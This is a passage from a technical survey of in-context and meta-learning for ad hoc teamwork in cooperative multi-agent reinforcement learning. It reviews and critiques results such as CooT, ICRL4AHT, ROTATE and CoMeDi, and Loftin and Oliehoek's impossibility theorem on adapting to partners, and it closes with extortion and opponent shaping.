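CooT's returns, averaged over the five kitchens, rose during the first 15 episodes with a new partner and then levelled off. In the ring with more recipes, they kept rising through all 50. The context never holds more than five episodes, so the later gains cannot come from accumulating evidence. More likely, better episodes replace worse ones, and the context comes to resemble the skilled play in the training data.

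In Coordination Ring, CooT's score rose from 33.9 with one episode of context to 34.4 with three and 41.1 with five, then fell to 36.0 with seven. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to outdated episodes, but it may also be noise, since CooT's scores in this kitchen varied by several points between training runs. Shuffling all the steps in the training contexts lowered the score to 29.4, while shuffling blocks of 20 steps did not lower it. DPT's general method does not need ordered contexts, but order may matter here because a partner's habits may be visible only in a sequence of moves.

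The short context also helps when the partner changes. In six trials where the partner changed abruptly, CooT took between one and six episodes to reach its usual score with the new partner. It does not need to detect the change, because after five episodes the context contains nothing from the old partner.

Wang and colleagues also had 36 people play Coordination Ring for eight rounds with each of four agents. Average returns were 63.5 with CooT, 53.0 with MEP (another policy trained with a varied population), 51.0 with behaviour cloning and 40.5 with HSP. Half of the participants chose CooT as the best partner. Participants rated its adaptivity at 3.1, only slightly above MEP's 2.9, though nine people described CooT as adapting and only four said so of MEP. The participants were learning too, so the team scores don't measure how much CooT itself adapted.

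In a football game with two unfamiliar teammates, CooT scored 2.5 goals per episode and behaviour cloning scored 2.0, but this difference was smaller than the variation between CooT's training runs.

### A benchmark where adaptation did not appear

Jing and colleagues found almost no adaptation in ICRL4AHT, a benchmark they released in May 2026 and revised in October. It uses OvercookedV2, a harder version of Overcooked in which players see only the 5 × 5 squares around them. A correct delivery earns 20 points and changes the required recipe, while a wrong delivery loses 20. In some kitchens, players must also give up 5 points to see the recipe.

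For each kitchen, Jing and colleagues trained a new agent with each of 80 partners that had been trained by reinforcement learning, and recorded the agent's learning history. They kept about 150 million of the 1.2 billion recorded steps, favouring histories with large improvements and high final scores. They used the histories directly to train Algorithm Distillation. For DPT, they labelled the recorded states with the actions of each agent's final policy.

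The test partners were scripted and came in four families of five variants each. Recipe-aware partners look up the recipe and try to follow it, but contribute little by themselves. Territorial partners keep to one part of the kitchen, and some variants are designed to block passages or hoard items. Assembly-line partners specialise in one stage of the work, such as plating. Utility-greedy partners do whatever currently seems most valuable and can complete orders alone. Every learner played 100 episodes with each partner.

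Jing and colleagues also tested an offline version of AMAGO, a meta-reinforcement-learning method. It learned from the same recordings, but its objective was to maximise return instead of to predict actions. The mean returns were:

| Test | Algorithm Distillation | DPT | Offline AMAGO | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, known kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

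For Algorithm Distillation and DPT, returns stayed flat from episode to episode in almost every setting, and AMAGO showed no clear improvement either. The average return over the last 20 episodes was hardly higher than over the first 20. This comparison would miss most of the gain of a learner that adapted within five episodes, but the episode-by-episode curves also show no early rise.

### What the averages hide

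According to the abstract, the methods "frequently underperform random baselines" with both new partners and new kitchens. The detailed results for the known kitchens do not match this claim.

| Known kitchen | Algorithm Distillation | DPT | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| coord simple | 12.5 | 12.5 | 7.7 |
| coord ring | 13.0 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| test simple | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.4 |
| demo simple | 13.0 | 13.0 | 12.4 |
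| demo wide | 5.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| test wide | −7.9 | −15.9 | 0.0 |

The trained methods do worse than random play only in "test wide". The main text also gives wrong overall averages of 12.4 for DPT, 9.1 for Algorithm Distillation and 5.5 for random play. These numbers match single entries for other methods, namely random play in "demo simple", DPT in "demo wide" and Algorithm Distillation in "demo wide".

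In the first four kitchens, the two trained methods score almost the same with every family of partners: 0 with the recipe-aware and territorial partners, 10 to 12 with the assembly-line partners, and 40 with the utility-greedy partners. The partner seems to determine the score, since two networks trained in different ways probably wouldn't score so similarly if their own decisions mattered much. Even random play scores between 35 and 40 with the utility-greedy partners in these kitchens. A return of 40 means two deliveries and may be the maximum possible, so a flat curve at that level isn't evidence that a method failed to adapt.

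A flat curve at 0 is such evidence only if a better learner could have scored more. Jing and colleagues give no best-response scores for the four scripted families, whereas Wang and colleagues list one for each of their test partners in Overcooked. A better learner probably could have scored more, since the agents in the recordings reached about 40 with their own partners, but nobody knows how much more with, say, a territorial partner that blocks the way.

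"Test wide" is more informative. With recipe-aware partners, Algorithm Distillation scored −18.0 and DPT −23.4, while random play scored 0. The trained learners probably lost points because they were skilled enough to deliver dishes but often delivered the wrong ones, whereas random play almost never gets far enough to make that mistake. Each wrong delivery lost 20 points, there were only two recipes, and delivering nothing would have scored better. A learner able to adapt had 100 episodes to discover this, so here the flat curves do indicate a failure to adapt.

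The results in new kitchens are harder to interpret as a test of adaptation. Each learner trained in one kitchen and then played in a similar one, for example with the pot and the serving counter on opposite sides. Because the training data covered only one kitchen, the outer loop did not train the network to adapt to another. In one of the two test kitchens, DPT scored 13.2, slightly better than random play at 11.7. In the other, random play beat the trained methods, and nearly all of its advantage came from games with utility-greedy partners. It scored 17.9 with those partners, while the trained methods scored about 3, apparently because the trained agents got in the way of partners who could manage alone.

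### More context, larger networks and the partner's actions

Jing and colleagues tried several remedies. They extended the context from 500 steps to as many as 10,000. In "test wide", DPT's score improved from −15.9 to −8.7 with a 2,000-step context, while Algorithm Distillation's fell from −7.9 to −8.8. Even longer contexts added little. They also tripled the number of layers, made the layers wider, and trained for five times as many steps, which brought modest gains but left the curves flat. Replacing the transformer with a recurrent network hardly changed the scores.

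They also added the partner's actions to the input, including those the learner could not see. They write that this made DPT much worse with recipe-aware partners in "test wide", but the score they report rose from −23.4 to −14.5. Algorithm Distillation's score in the same setting rose from −18.0 to −2.2. However, Algorithm Distillation gained less than one point over all known kitchens and lost about three in the new kitchens. Neither method's curves began to rise, so the extra information prevented some mistakes but did not produce adaptation.

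### Why the two studies may disagree

One explanation is that CooT's test was easier because its training and test partners came from similar sources. Wang and colleagues dispute this because, in their samples from Coordination Ring, the training partners' action probabilities differed more from the test partners' than a random policy's did. But a random policy keeps some probability on every action, so it can never differ from a partner as much as a policy that confidently chooses other actions. The comparison therefore does not show that the test partners' preferences were new.

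Jing and colleagues tested a much larger shift, from learned partners to scripted ones. Their methods scored somewhat better with held-out learned partners but still adapted poorly. The difference between training and test partners may therefore explain part of the low scores, but it cannot by itself explain the flat curves.

The difference in visibility may matter more. CooT used the original Overcooked, where the learner can see the whole kitchen, including its partner. In OvercookedV2 the partner is often out of sight, and neither training method rewards the learner for going to look. Adding the partner's actions solves only part of this problem, because "move left" means little if the learner doesn't know where the partner is.

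Rewards are also more informative in CooT's kitchens. The best responses there earned between 40 and 220 points per episode, excluding three test partners with whom no agent could score, while the recorded agents in ICRL4AHT finished at about 40. A learner that earns nothing in episode after episode cannot use its rewards to work out which of its actions suit the partner.

CooT learned from far fewer recordings, so the amount of data is unlikely to explain its better results, but the content of the data may. Each history in ICRL4AHT covers 146 episodes but keeps only the first 100 of the 400 steps in each. The standard context of 500 steps therefore spans five episodes, or about 3% of the learning process, and contains little improvement for Algorithm Distillation to copy. The recorded agents also trained in 1,024 copies of the kitchen at once, but each history covers only one copy, so it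 leaves out most of the experience that made the agent improve.

These problems affect DPT less, since its labels already show good play. But DPT learns to adapt only if the best action depends on the partner. If one way of playing suits all 80 training partners, the network can predict every label from the current state and ignore the context. In Coordination Ring, Wang and colleagues swapped the best responses among their partners and found that returns were high only in the original pairs, so using the context could help CooT predict the right actions. Jing and colleagues could run the same check by pairing each recorded agent's final policy with the other 79 training partners. If the policies scored nearly as well with those partners as with their own, the transformer had little to gain from learning to adapt.

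## Where the training partners come from

How much a learner can gain by adapting depends on the partners it trains with. Let $J_p(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ with partner $p$. The most that adaptation can add over a population $\mathcal{P}$ is

$$\Delta(\mathcal{P}) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[\max_{\pi} J_p(\pi)\right] - \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[J_p(\pi)\right],$$

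where the second maximum covers only policies that ignore the history. The first term is the average score of a learner that knows its partner from the start, and the second is the score of the best compromise. In the lever game $\Delta$ is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 per round. If it is zero, the outer loop has no reason to produce a learner that adapts.

The training population also determines which differences between partners the learner can handle. PACE adapted to new partners only when their preferred recipes had appeared in training, and Charakorn and colleagues' networks did worse with unfamiliar partners when the training languages were all alike.

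### Five training partners and 625 strangers

In *Assistax*, Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025) simulated a robot arm that helps a person with tasks such as eating, brushing teeth and washing in bed. For each task, they trained 630 simulated people together with robots, then discarded the robots. The people differ in their disabilities and in how much force, speed and repeated contact they like, and the robot earns extra reward for respecting these preferences.

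In the main test, a new robot trained with only five of these people and was then tested with the other 625. Hinckeldey and colleagues made this hard on purpose by choosing the five who cared most about speed. The robot scored much lower with the other 625, almost entirely because it lost the reward for respecting preferences. The gap shrank considerably when the robot trained with more partners or with a random sample of partners, though Hinckeldey and colleagues give no figures for either change. The effect of random sampling suggests that the variety of partners matters as well as their number.

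This tests generalisation more than adaptation. The robot's network has no memory, and both agents observe the preferences when these count towards the reward. The robot therefore had to act on preferences it could read, rather than find out what its partner wanted. Because all five partners cared mostly about speed, it had little chance to learn what the other preference values meant.

### Saved checkpoints and different seeds

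Self-play is the cheapest source of partners, because runs with different random seeds can end in different conventions. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, describe the best-known method of this kind, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which Strouse and colleagues proposed in 2021. It trains one agent with self-play agents saved at different points in their training. With $N$ seeds and $K$ saved copies per seed, the objective is

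$$\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{NK} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\pi_\theta, \pi_i^{(k)}).$$

This procedure does not ensure that runs with different seeds learn different conventions. If each run of the lever game settles on one of the five levers at random, five runs cover only 3.4 different levers on average.

The early copies add less skilled partners. Training with them prepares the learner for clumsy partners but gives it little reward to learn from. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* gives this as a possible reason for the low scores of TALENTS and GAMMA in the kitchen with the strictest division of labour, since many of their generated partners were ineffective or uncooperative.

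*Behaviour-conditioned policies for cooperative reinforcement learning tasks* (Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2021) trained a meta-learner with partners of different skill levels. Two agents on an 11 × 11 grid had to collect four objects and then a final one in as few steps as possible. The partners were untrained, half-trained and fully trained agents from self-play, each labelled by skill. A recurrent network learned to predict the label from the partner's play, while a separate policy without memory trained with the true label as an input. At test time, the policy received the predicted label instead.

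The test partners came from a self-play population that the learner had not trained with. The table gives the average number of steps per episode, with an ordinary recurrent policy for comparison.

| Partner | Behaviour-conditioned policy | Recurrent policy | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 15.9 | 17.8 | 12.9 |
| Half-trained | 22.9 | 25.4 | not given |
| Untrained | 28.0 | 31.8 | 26.2 |

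The optimal figure for the untrained partner assumes that the learner collects everything itself. A better partner shortens the episode whether or not the learner adapts, so these results don't by themselves show the quick adaptation that Keurulainen and colleagues see in them. The separate policy may also have done better because a network without memory is easier to train. Running that policy with a wrong or constant label would show how much the prediction contributes.

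They also tried a ten-round matrix game in which the partner drew its actions from a hidden probability distribution. Both their method and RL² did well when the partner strongly favoured one action, and their method did better when the partner's choices were more even. However, the policy always receives the true label during training, so it gains nothing by probing the partner. The method also requires the designer to know which property of the partner matters, and here it was a single property with three values.

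### Partners that need different responses

A designer can make partners more varied by rewarding them for behaving differently from one another. TrajeDi, a 2021 method, does this by making the probabilities of whole sequences of play differ across the population. But like PACE's identification bonus, it also rewards differences that do not require a different response, and these leave $\Delta$ unchanged.

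BRDiv, short for best-response diversity, targets the responses instead. It trains pairs, each consisting of a partner $\pi_i$ and an agent $\rho_i$ that learns the best response to it. With $J_{ij}$ for the return of $\pi_i$ with $\rho_j$, the objective is in outline

$$\max \; \sum_i J_{ii} + \alpha \sum_{i \neq j} \left( J_{ii} - J_{ij} \right).$$

The first sum rewards pairs that play well together. Each difference in the second sum is how much a learner loses by mistaking partner $i$ for partner $j$, so a high total means a learner gains a lot by telling the partners apart. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach adversarial diversity, since it seeks teams that cooperate well internally and badly with each other.

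A sum can be large even if two of the pairs are nearly identical, as long as the others differ enough. LBRDiv, a later version, turns the differences into constraints. It maximises $\sum_i J_{ii}$ on the condition that

$$J_{ii} \geq J_{ij} + \tau \quad \text{and} \quad J_{ii} \geq J_{ji} + \tau \qquad \text{for all } j \neq i,$$

so every pair must beat every mixed pairing by a margin $\tau$. The aim is a small set of policies that includes a good response to any partner. In the lever game such a set has five members, and a sixth partner that always pulls the same lever cannot meet the constraints.

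CoMeDi builds its population one partner at a time. In outline, a new partner $\pi_n$ maximises

$$J(\pi_n, \pi_n) - \alpha \max_{i < n} J(\pi_n, \pi_i),$$

its score with a copy of itself minus its score with the earlier partner that suits it best. If the first partner always pulls the second lever, a newcomer that does the same gets $1 - \alpha$, while one that pulls the fourth lever gets 1.

### Sabotage

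An agent can score badly with a stranger because it follows a convention the stranger does not know, or because it recognises the stranger and stops cooperating, which is known as sabotage. Rewarding low cross-play scores encourages both. In Hanabi, for example, a sabotaging agent may deliberately play unplayable cards.

Wang, Nativi and colleagues designed a small game to study this. In each of five rounds, two players choose H, T or S. They get 1 point if both choose H or both choose T, and nothing if one chooses H and the other T. If either chooses S, they lose a point and the game ends.

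Suppose half of the training partners always play H and half always play T. A learner that guesses wrong in the first round can switch and still score 4. Now suppose that each partner instead plays S as soon as the other player fails to match it. The partners score 5 with their own kind as before, but a learner that guesses wrong once loses a point in the next round whatever it does. The learner's average scores are as follows.

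| Partners | Learner knows the partner | Learner never changes its move | Learner adapts after round one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play their own letter | 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Play S after a mismatch | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The saboteurs are the more diverse population as measured by $\Delta$, with a gap of 3 compared with 2.5. But adapting to them brings no benefit, because the only evidence about the partner arrives too late to use. A meta-learner needs partners that differ from each other and also let it recover from mistakes.

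CoMeDi counters sabotage with mixed play. The new partner plays with a stranger for a random number of steps, then continues from the same position with a copy of itself and earns reward for the play that follows. The position does not show whether the stranger has been replaced, so a partner that plays S after a mismatch also does so with its copy, losing a point when it could have scored up to 4. Mixed play therefore discourages giving up on the game while still allowing conventions that the stranger does not share.

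Wang and colleagues define sabotage by the incentive that produces it, because an agent can learn the same behaviour for a harmless reason. Their example is a kitchen robot that stops permanently when someone comes too close. It may have learned this for safety, or because training rewarded it for lowering its cross-play score. The distinction matters for designing an objective, but the learner has to deal with a blocked kitchen in both cases.

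### Partners aimed at the learner's weaknesses

FCP, BRDiv, LBRDiv and CoMeDi finish the population before the learner starts training. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for ad hoc teamwork, calls these two-stage methods and contrasts them with methods that train partners and learner together. ROTATE belongs to the second group. It looks for partners with whom the current learner does much worse than it could, a shortfall its designers call cooperative regret:

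$$\mathrm{CR}(s) = V_p^{*}(s) - V_p^{\theta}(s).$$

Here $V_p^{*}(s)$ is the highest return anyone could get with partner $p$ from state $s$, and $V_p^{\theta}(s)$ is what the learner gets.

Regret alone is a poor guide. Suppose a partner can choose X, which pays 5 whatever the learner does, or Y, which pays 1 or 0 depending on the learner's action. Only Y leaves room for regret, so a partner that maximises regret chooses it and makes everyone worse off. ROTATE therefore adds a reward for competence, and the new partner maximises

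$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim U}\left[\mathrm{CR}(s)\right] + \lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{cross-play}}\left[V_p^{*}(s)\right] + \lambda_2\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{own play}}\left[V_p^{*}(s)\right].$$

The partner reaches cross-play states when playing with the learner and own-play states when playing with its best response. $U$ draws from both equally. The $\lambda_1$ term discourages sabotage. After a mismatch in the five-round game, the best possible return is 4 with a partner that keeps playing T, but −1 with one that plays S. If $\lambda_1$ is large enough, this loss outweighs any regret the partner gains by sabotage.

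Wang and colleagues prove a lower limit on the competence of any partner that maximises this objective. With $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$, its average best-response return over the states in training is at least halfway between the worst average return a partner can inflict on the learner and the best average return any partner can reach with its own best response. In the five-round game, the last partner ROTATE generated almost never chose S in any of the 341 possible situations. Partners that maximised regret only from the start of the game almost always chose S in more than a third of those situations.

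In every iteration, ROTATE freezes the learner, trains a new partner and its best response from scratch, and adds the partner to a stored population. The learner then trains with partners drawn at random from the whole population. Without stored partners, the learner's test scores were lower in five of six tasks, presumably because it forgot earlier partners. Always drawing the partner with the highest regret could get training stuck on partners with whom nobody could do better, because some regret is unavoidable, as in the first round of the lever game.

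The test used a foraging game and the five standard Overcooked kitchens, with 9 to 13 held-out partners in each. Every method trained for the same number of steps. The comparison included Minimax Return, which generates partners that minimise the learner's score.

| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | FCP | BRDiv | Minimax Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging (% of food collected) | 89.5 | 85.8 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 19.0 |
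| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 129.0 | 100.3 | 107.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 181.6 | 175.0 | 258.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 44.8 | 64.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 78.3 | 66.8 | 77.9 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 83.1 | 87.2 | 36.3 |

The two methods with a safeguard against sabotage, ROTATE and CoMeDi, did best in four of the six tasks. BRDiv did poorly in most kitchens, although it had produced some of the test partners. Minimax Return did best only in Asymmetric Advantages, where each player can cook alone, and did worst in the two tasks where players must cooperate to score.

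ROTATE's lead over CoMeDi is small in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, and comparing randomly chosen training runs did not clearly favour either method in these two settings. The most cooperative partners were not always the best to train with. Medium values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ gave the highest test scores in Counter Circuit, while higher values were better in the foraging game. Since the scores are average returns, they do not measure how much of ROTATE's advantage comes from adapting to each partner and how much from a better general way of playing.

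### One partner and many environments

A varied population may not be necessary in every game. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) compared training with a rotating set of partners to IPPO, a standard method in which each agent learns independently with its usual team. In the one domain it studied, IPPO agents performed just as well with new teammates.

Jha and colleagues go further and keep a single partner on purpose. Their method, Cross-environment Cooperation (CEC), trains an agent by self-play in a different environment each episode. Population methods and CEC maximise, respectively,

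$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{P}} \left[ J(\pi, \pi^p; m) \right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}} \left[ J(\pi, \pi; m) \right].$$

On the left, the environment $m$ stays the same and the partner varies, while on the right the environment varies and the agent always plays with itself. A habit such as "I take the upper square" is useless when the squares are in different places each time, so the agent has to learn what the task requires.

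In a simple test, two agents had to move to different target squares. With partners from other training runs, CEC reached 0.931 of the maximum reward on a layout it had never seen, compared with 0.955 for an ideal player. When the agents could see only the 3 × 3 squares around them, CEC scored 0.74, FCP 0.61 and plain self-play 0.03.

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ solvable kitchens, and trained every method for 3 billion steps. One of the methods, E3T, uses self-play, makes the partner's actions partly random and learns to predict them. FCP and E3T had trained in the five standard kitchens and CEC had not, yet CEC had the highest average cross-play score. Training CEC for another 100 million steps in each test kitchen raised its score substantially. In 100 newly generated kitchens, FCP and E3T scored zero.

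We can learn little about partners from the zeros, because these agents had trained in only one kitchen. The cross-play scores in the standard kitchens are also hard to compare, because each agent played with agents from other runs of its own method. A high score may partly mean that a method's agents resemble each other. When Jha and colleagues paired agents from different methods, CEC worked with the others about as well as the population methods did. This is a remarkable result for an agent that had never seen the kitchens, but it doesn't show that varied environments prepare an agent for new partners better than varied partners do.

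Eighty people also played with the agents, half in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. CEC scored significantly higher than FCP but lower than E3T. Participants nevertheless rated CEC the most adaptive and least frustrating partner, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suspect CEC loses points by going along with people who play badly.

It is unclear whether CEC adapts in the sense of learning about its partner. It has a recurrent network, and a version without memory failed to learn even the game with two squares. But that version was playing with a copy of itself, so CEC may need memory to solve the task rather than to learn about its partner. Self-play also doesn't reward an agent for finding out who its partner is. An agent needs to know only its partner's current position to step out of the way, and a fixed rule for doing this in any kitchen would explain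 both the few collisions and the good ratings.

Some conventions could survive the change of environment. Two agents could still share the habit of walking clockwise in a rotated kitchen, because rotation preserves that direction. Erasing CEC's memory halfway through an episode with an unfamiliar partner would directly test whether it had learned something about that partner. If it had, its score should drop more than it does after the same erasure when it plays with a copy of itself.

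The one attempt to combine varied environments with varied partners lowered performance. When Jha and colleagues trained CEC with E3T's partly random partner, the average score in the standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. Training was noisier and may have needed more time or a larger network. Random actions are also a crude form of variety, since they make a partner less predictable without giving the learner a convention to discover.

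## Partners that respond to the learner or have aims of their own

With partners who play S after a mismatch, one wrong guess ruins the rest of the game. These partners follow a fixed rule, so formally each can still be treated as a task. But a learner that explores before settling on a strategy also relies on failed attempts leaving the partner unchanged. Pulling the wrong lever on a machine does not change the machine, but a partner may remember a failed attempt and treat the learner differently from then on.

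### First moves that cannot be undone

Suppose the learner can open a long game with A or B. Some partners permanently refuse to work with anyone who opens with A, and the rest permanently refuse to work with anyone who opens with B. The learner earns 1 in every round if the partner accepts its opening, and nothing if the partner refuses. Each partner accepts one of the openings, but neither opening is safe with both kinds of partner. As with the partners who play S, the learner finds out which kind it has too late to use the information. The best it can guarantee is an even chance of being accepted, by tossing a coin to choose its opening.

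A learner that knows how common each kind of partner is can do better. If 90% of partners refuse A, opening with B succeeds 90% of the time. Meta-training can teach the learner this, because the outer loop makes openings that ended well more likely. But that success rate is not guaranteed with a different mix of partners. If only 10% refuse A, the same learner succeeds 10% of the time, while the coin succeeds half the time whatever the mix.

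Sometimes the learner can probe safely before it commits. If waiting one round earns nothing but reveals the partner's kind without provoking the partner, waiting is better than opening with B in any game of more than ten rounds.

Such mistakes do more harm in real use than in simulated training. In simulation, the training program provides a new partner after every failure, so the outer loop can ruin thousands of partnerships to find the better opening. A household robot can't start over with a person who has lost patience with it.

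### Regret when the partner reacts

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, asked whether a clever enough learner could do without such a bet. In their setting, a learner and a partner play the same matrix game forever. The learner knows the payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1, and sees every past move. It does not know the partner's strategy, which may depend on the whole history. If $G(a_n, b_n)$ is the payoff in round $n$, learner $\pi$ scores

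$$V(\pi, p) = \liminf_{s \to \infty} \; \mathbb{E} \left[ \frac{1}{s} \sum_{n=1}^{s} G(a_n, b_n) \right]$$

with partner $p$, which is its average payoff per round in the long run. (The lower limit covers cases where the average never settles.) This is a lenient measure. A learner may lose a million rounds at the start without lowering its score, as long as it plays well afterwards.

Loftin and Oliehoek compare the learner with a finite set $E$ of simple strategies, called experts, such as "always pull the third lever". The learner's adaptive regret is

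$$\mathcal{R}(\pi, p) = \max_{e \in E} V(e, p) - V(\pi, p).$$

The first term is the reward the best expert would have earned if it had played from the first round, with the partner reacting to its moves. The more common external regret instead uses the expert that would have done best against the partner's recorded moves, which ignores how the partner would have responded to different play.

Their first example resembles the game with two openings. One partner plays for a payoff of 2 as long as the learner has only ever chosen $a^1$. If the learner chooses $a^2$ even once, the partner switches permanently to a safe action with a payoff of 1. Another partner does the same with $a^1$ and $a^2$ swapped. A learner can guarantee at most 1.5 with both partners, by choosing one action at random and sticking to it, so it always has a regret of 0.5. Loftin and Oliehoek concede that such unforgiving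 partners may seem unrealistic among agents that want to cooperate, though an agent might well fall back on a safe strategy when its partner surprises it. They therefore exclude these partners and ask whether a learner can learn reliably with forgiving ones.

A learner can test each expert for a fixed number of rounds and trust the result if its partner forgives past play quickly enough. A partner is called flexible if, whatever has happened before, an expert's average payoff over the next $s$ rounds differs from a fixed value $\mu_e$ by at most $c s^{-r}$ in expectation, for some constants $c$ and $r$. The strategic experts algorithm, an existing method, has no adaptive regret with flexible partners.

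But many ordinary learning rules are not flexible. Fictitious play, for example, chooses the best response to how often the other player has used each action so far. In the game above, after a thousand rounds of $a^1$ it needs about a thousand rounds of $a^2$ to change its mind. The longer the history, the longer the test has to be. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore weaken the condition and call a partner open-ended if

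$$V(e, p \mid h) = \mu_e \qquad \text{for every expert } e \text{ and every history } h.$$

With an open-ended partner, a learner that commits to expert $e$ from now on earns that expert's full value in the long run, whatever it has done before, but there is no limit on how long this takes. A partner that uses fictitious play meets this condition in every fully cooperative matrix game when the experts are fixed actions.

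### The impossibility theorem

Their main theorem states that for every $N \geq 3$ there is an $N \times N$ game with a finite set of experts such that, for every learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ and every $\delta$ between 0 and $(N-2)/N$, there exists an open-ended partner $p$ with

$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{A}, p) \geq \frac{1}{2} \left[ \frac{N-2}{N} - \delta \right]^2 .$$

The proof uses the lever game with $N$ levers, where each expert pulls one fixed lever every round. Since $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small, the bound is essentially 0.18 points per round for five levers and 0.48 for a hundred. So for any learner, there is a forgiving partner with whom it permanently does worse than it would have by always pulling some fixed lever.

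The proof constructs this partner from the learner's algorithm. If the learner eventually settles on one lever, the partner pulls levers at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. The partner then chooses the lever the learner was least likely to settle on. It pulls that lever whenever the learner pulled it in the previous round, and otherwise continues at random. With five levers, the learner has at most a 1/5 chance of having settled on the chosen lever, and if it settled on another, it earns an average of 1/5 per round forever. Its overall average is therefore at most about 2/5, although it would have earned 1 per round with the chosen lever.

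If the learner never stops exploring, the partner instead works out how long the learner is likely to stay with its current lever, pulls at random for longer than that, and only then starts to match. The partner halves its allowed chance of misjudging the learner each time, so the chance of ever misjudging it stays small. Any lever would give a reward of 1 to a learner that stayed with it, but this learner has nearly always switched before the partner starts to match. It earns about 1/5 and never sees evidence that staying longer would have earned more.

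A learner could also decide at random whether to settle or to keep exploring. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that it never settles when its partner pulls at random, and write $x$ for $(N-2)/N - \delta$. The partner picks whichever of the two plans hurts more, so the regret is at least

$$\max \{\, x - \gamma, \; \gamma x \,\}.$$

The learner does best with $\gamma = x/(1+x)$, which makes the two equal. Its regret is then at least $x^2/(1+x)$, which is never less than the theorem's $x^2/2$ and is about 0.225 for five levers.

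Loftin and Oliehoek also define a more lenient regret, which compares the learner only with what each expert could still earn after the worst possible start. The bound stays the same because, with an open-ended partner, the learner can recover from any start.

The theorem shows that for each learner there is a partner that defeats it, but not that one partner defeats all learners or that such partners are common. The partner also has to predict the learner, and if the learner mixes settling and exploring, the partner's strategy may not be computable. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner could succeed with all computable open-ended partners.

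For meta-learning, the theorem rules out a search procedure guaranteed to work with every partner that reacts to the learner. It does not affect the average over a population $\mathcal{P}$ whose members do not depend on the learner. That independence may fail after deployment if other people can study the learner and build partners tailored to it.

### Assuming that the partner is sensible

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest restricting the partner's reasons for adapting rather than how fast it adapts. One proposal, computational rationality, assumes that the partner plays a best response to its beliefs about the learner, and the simplest one if several are equally good. In a game with a shared reward, this would exclude both kinds of partner in the example with two openings. If the partner expects some learners to open with A, refusing them forever loses reward and so is not a best response. If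 it expects none, a strategy that includes this rule is not the simplest best response. A partner that is unsure what the learner will do may still have good reason to adapt.

The other proposal borrows the idea of cognitive hierarchies from economics. Level-0 strategies do not react to the learner, level-1 strategies adapt to a partner who does not react, and higher-level strategies account for partners who adapt. A learner could then assume an upper limit on its partner's level. Neither proposal yet comes with an algorithm or a proof that it is sufficient.

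A practical alternative is to train with partners that adapt. *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, from February 2026, points out that people adjust to a robot, while the partners in most training populations do not. But when both agents learn together, they often develop the private conventions seen in self-play. The paper models the team as an interactive POMDP, in which the hidden state includes how the other agent reasons. The learner therefore has to infer how its partner adapts, though it still depends on having trained with the right kinds of adaptation.

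### Extortion

When partners share a reward, the learner gains nothing by making its partner worse off, but it may when their rewards are separate. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3.

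Now suppose one player cooperates with probability 0.8 if the other cooperated in the previous round, and never if the other defected. If the other player cooperates in a fraction $q$ of all rounds, the long-run scores are

$$-2 + 1.2\,q \quad \text{for the first player} \qquad \text{and} \qquad -2 + 0.6\,q \quad \text{for the second.}$$

The second player does best by always cooperating. It then gets −1.4, while the first player gets −0.8, more than the −1 it would get if both always cooperated. The first player's strategy is an example of extortion, which Press and Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner gets the larger share of the gains when its opponent plays its best response.

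A learner that quickly finds the best response is therefore especially easy to extort. A player that sticks to tit-for-tat, copying the partner's previous move, ends up in mutual defection with this extortioner, and both get −2. This is worse for the player in the short term, but it gives an extortioner that learns from its results an incentive to offer better terms.

Refusing to adapt also has a drawback, because the extortioner follows exactly the same rule as a well-meaning tit-for-tat player who fails to cooperate one time in five. The learner cannot tell the two apart by observation while both keep to that rule. They differ only in whether they would change it if the learner refused to adapt, and refusing to adapt to a partner who is merely clumsy destroys the cooperation that was possible.

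### Steering a partner that learns

An agent can also learn to exploit its partner's adaptation. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines shaping as acting to manipulate a co-player's learning and, through it, the co-player's later behavior. Meta-MAPG, whose gradient includes the partner's learning, can shape a partner only through its choice of starting weights. M-FOS, from Lu and colleagues, can change its plan after every episode.

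M-FOS turns the partner's learning process into a larger game. One step of this game is a whole episode of the original, and a move is the choice of the policy to use in the next episode. With $\phi_t$ for the learner's policy in episode $t$, $\psi_t$ for the partner's and $R$ for the learner's return, a meta-policy $\pi_\theta$ maximises

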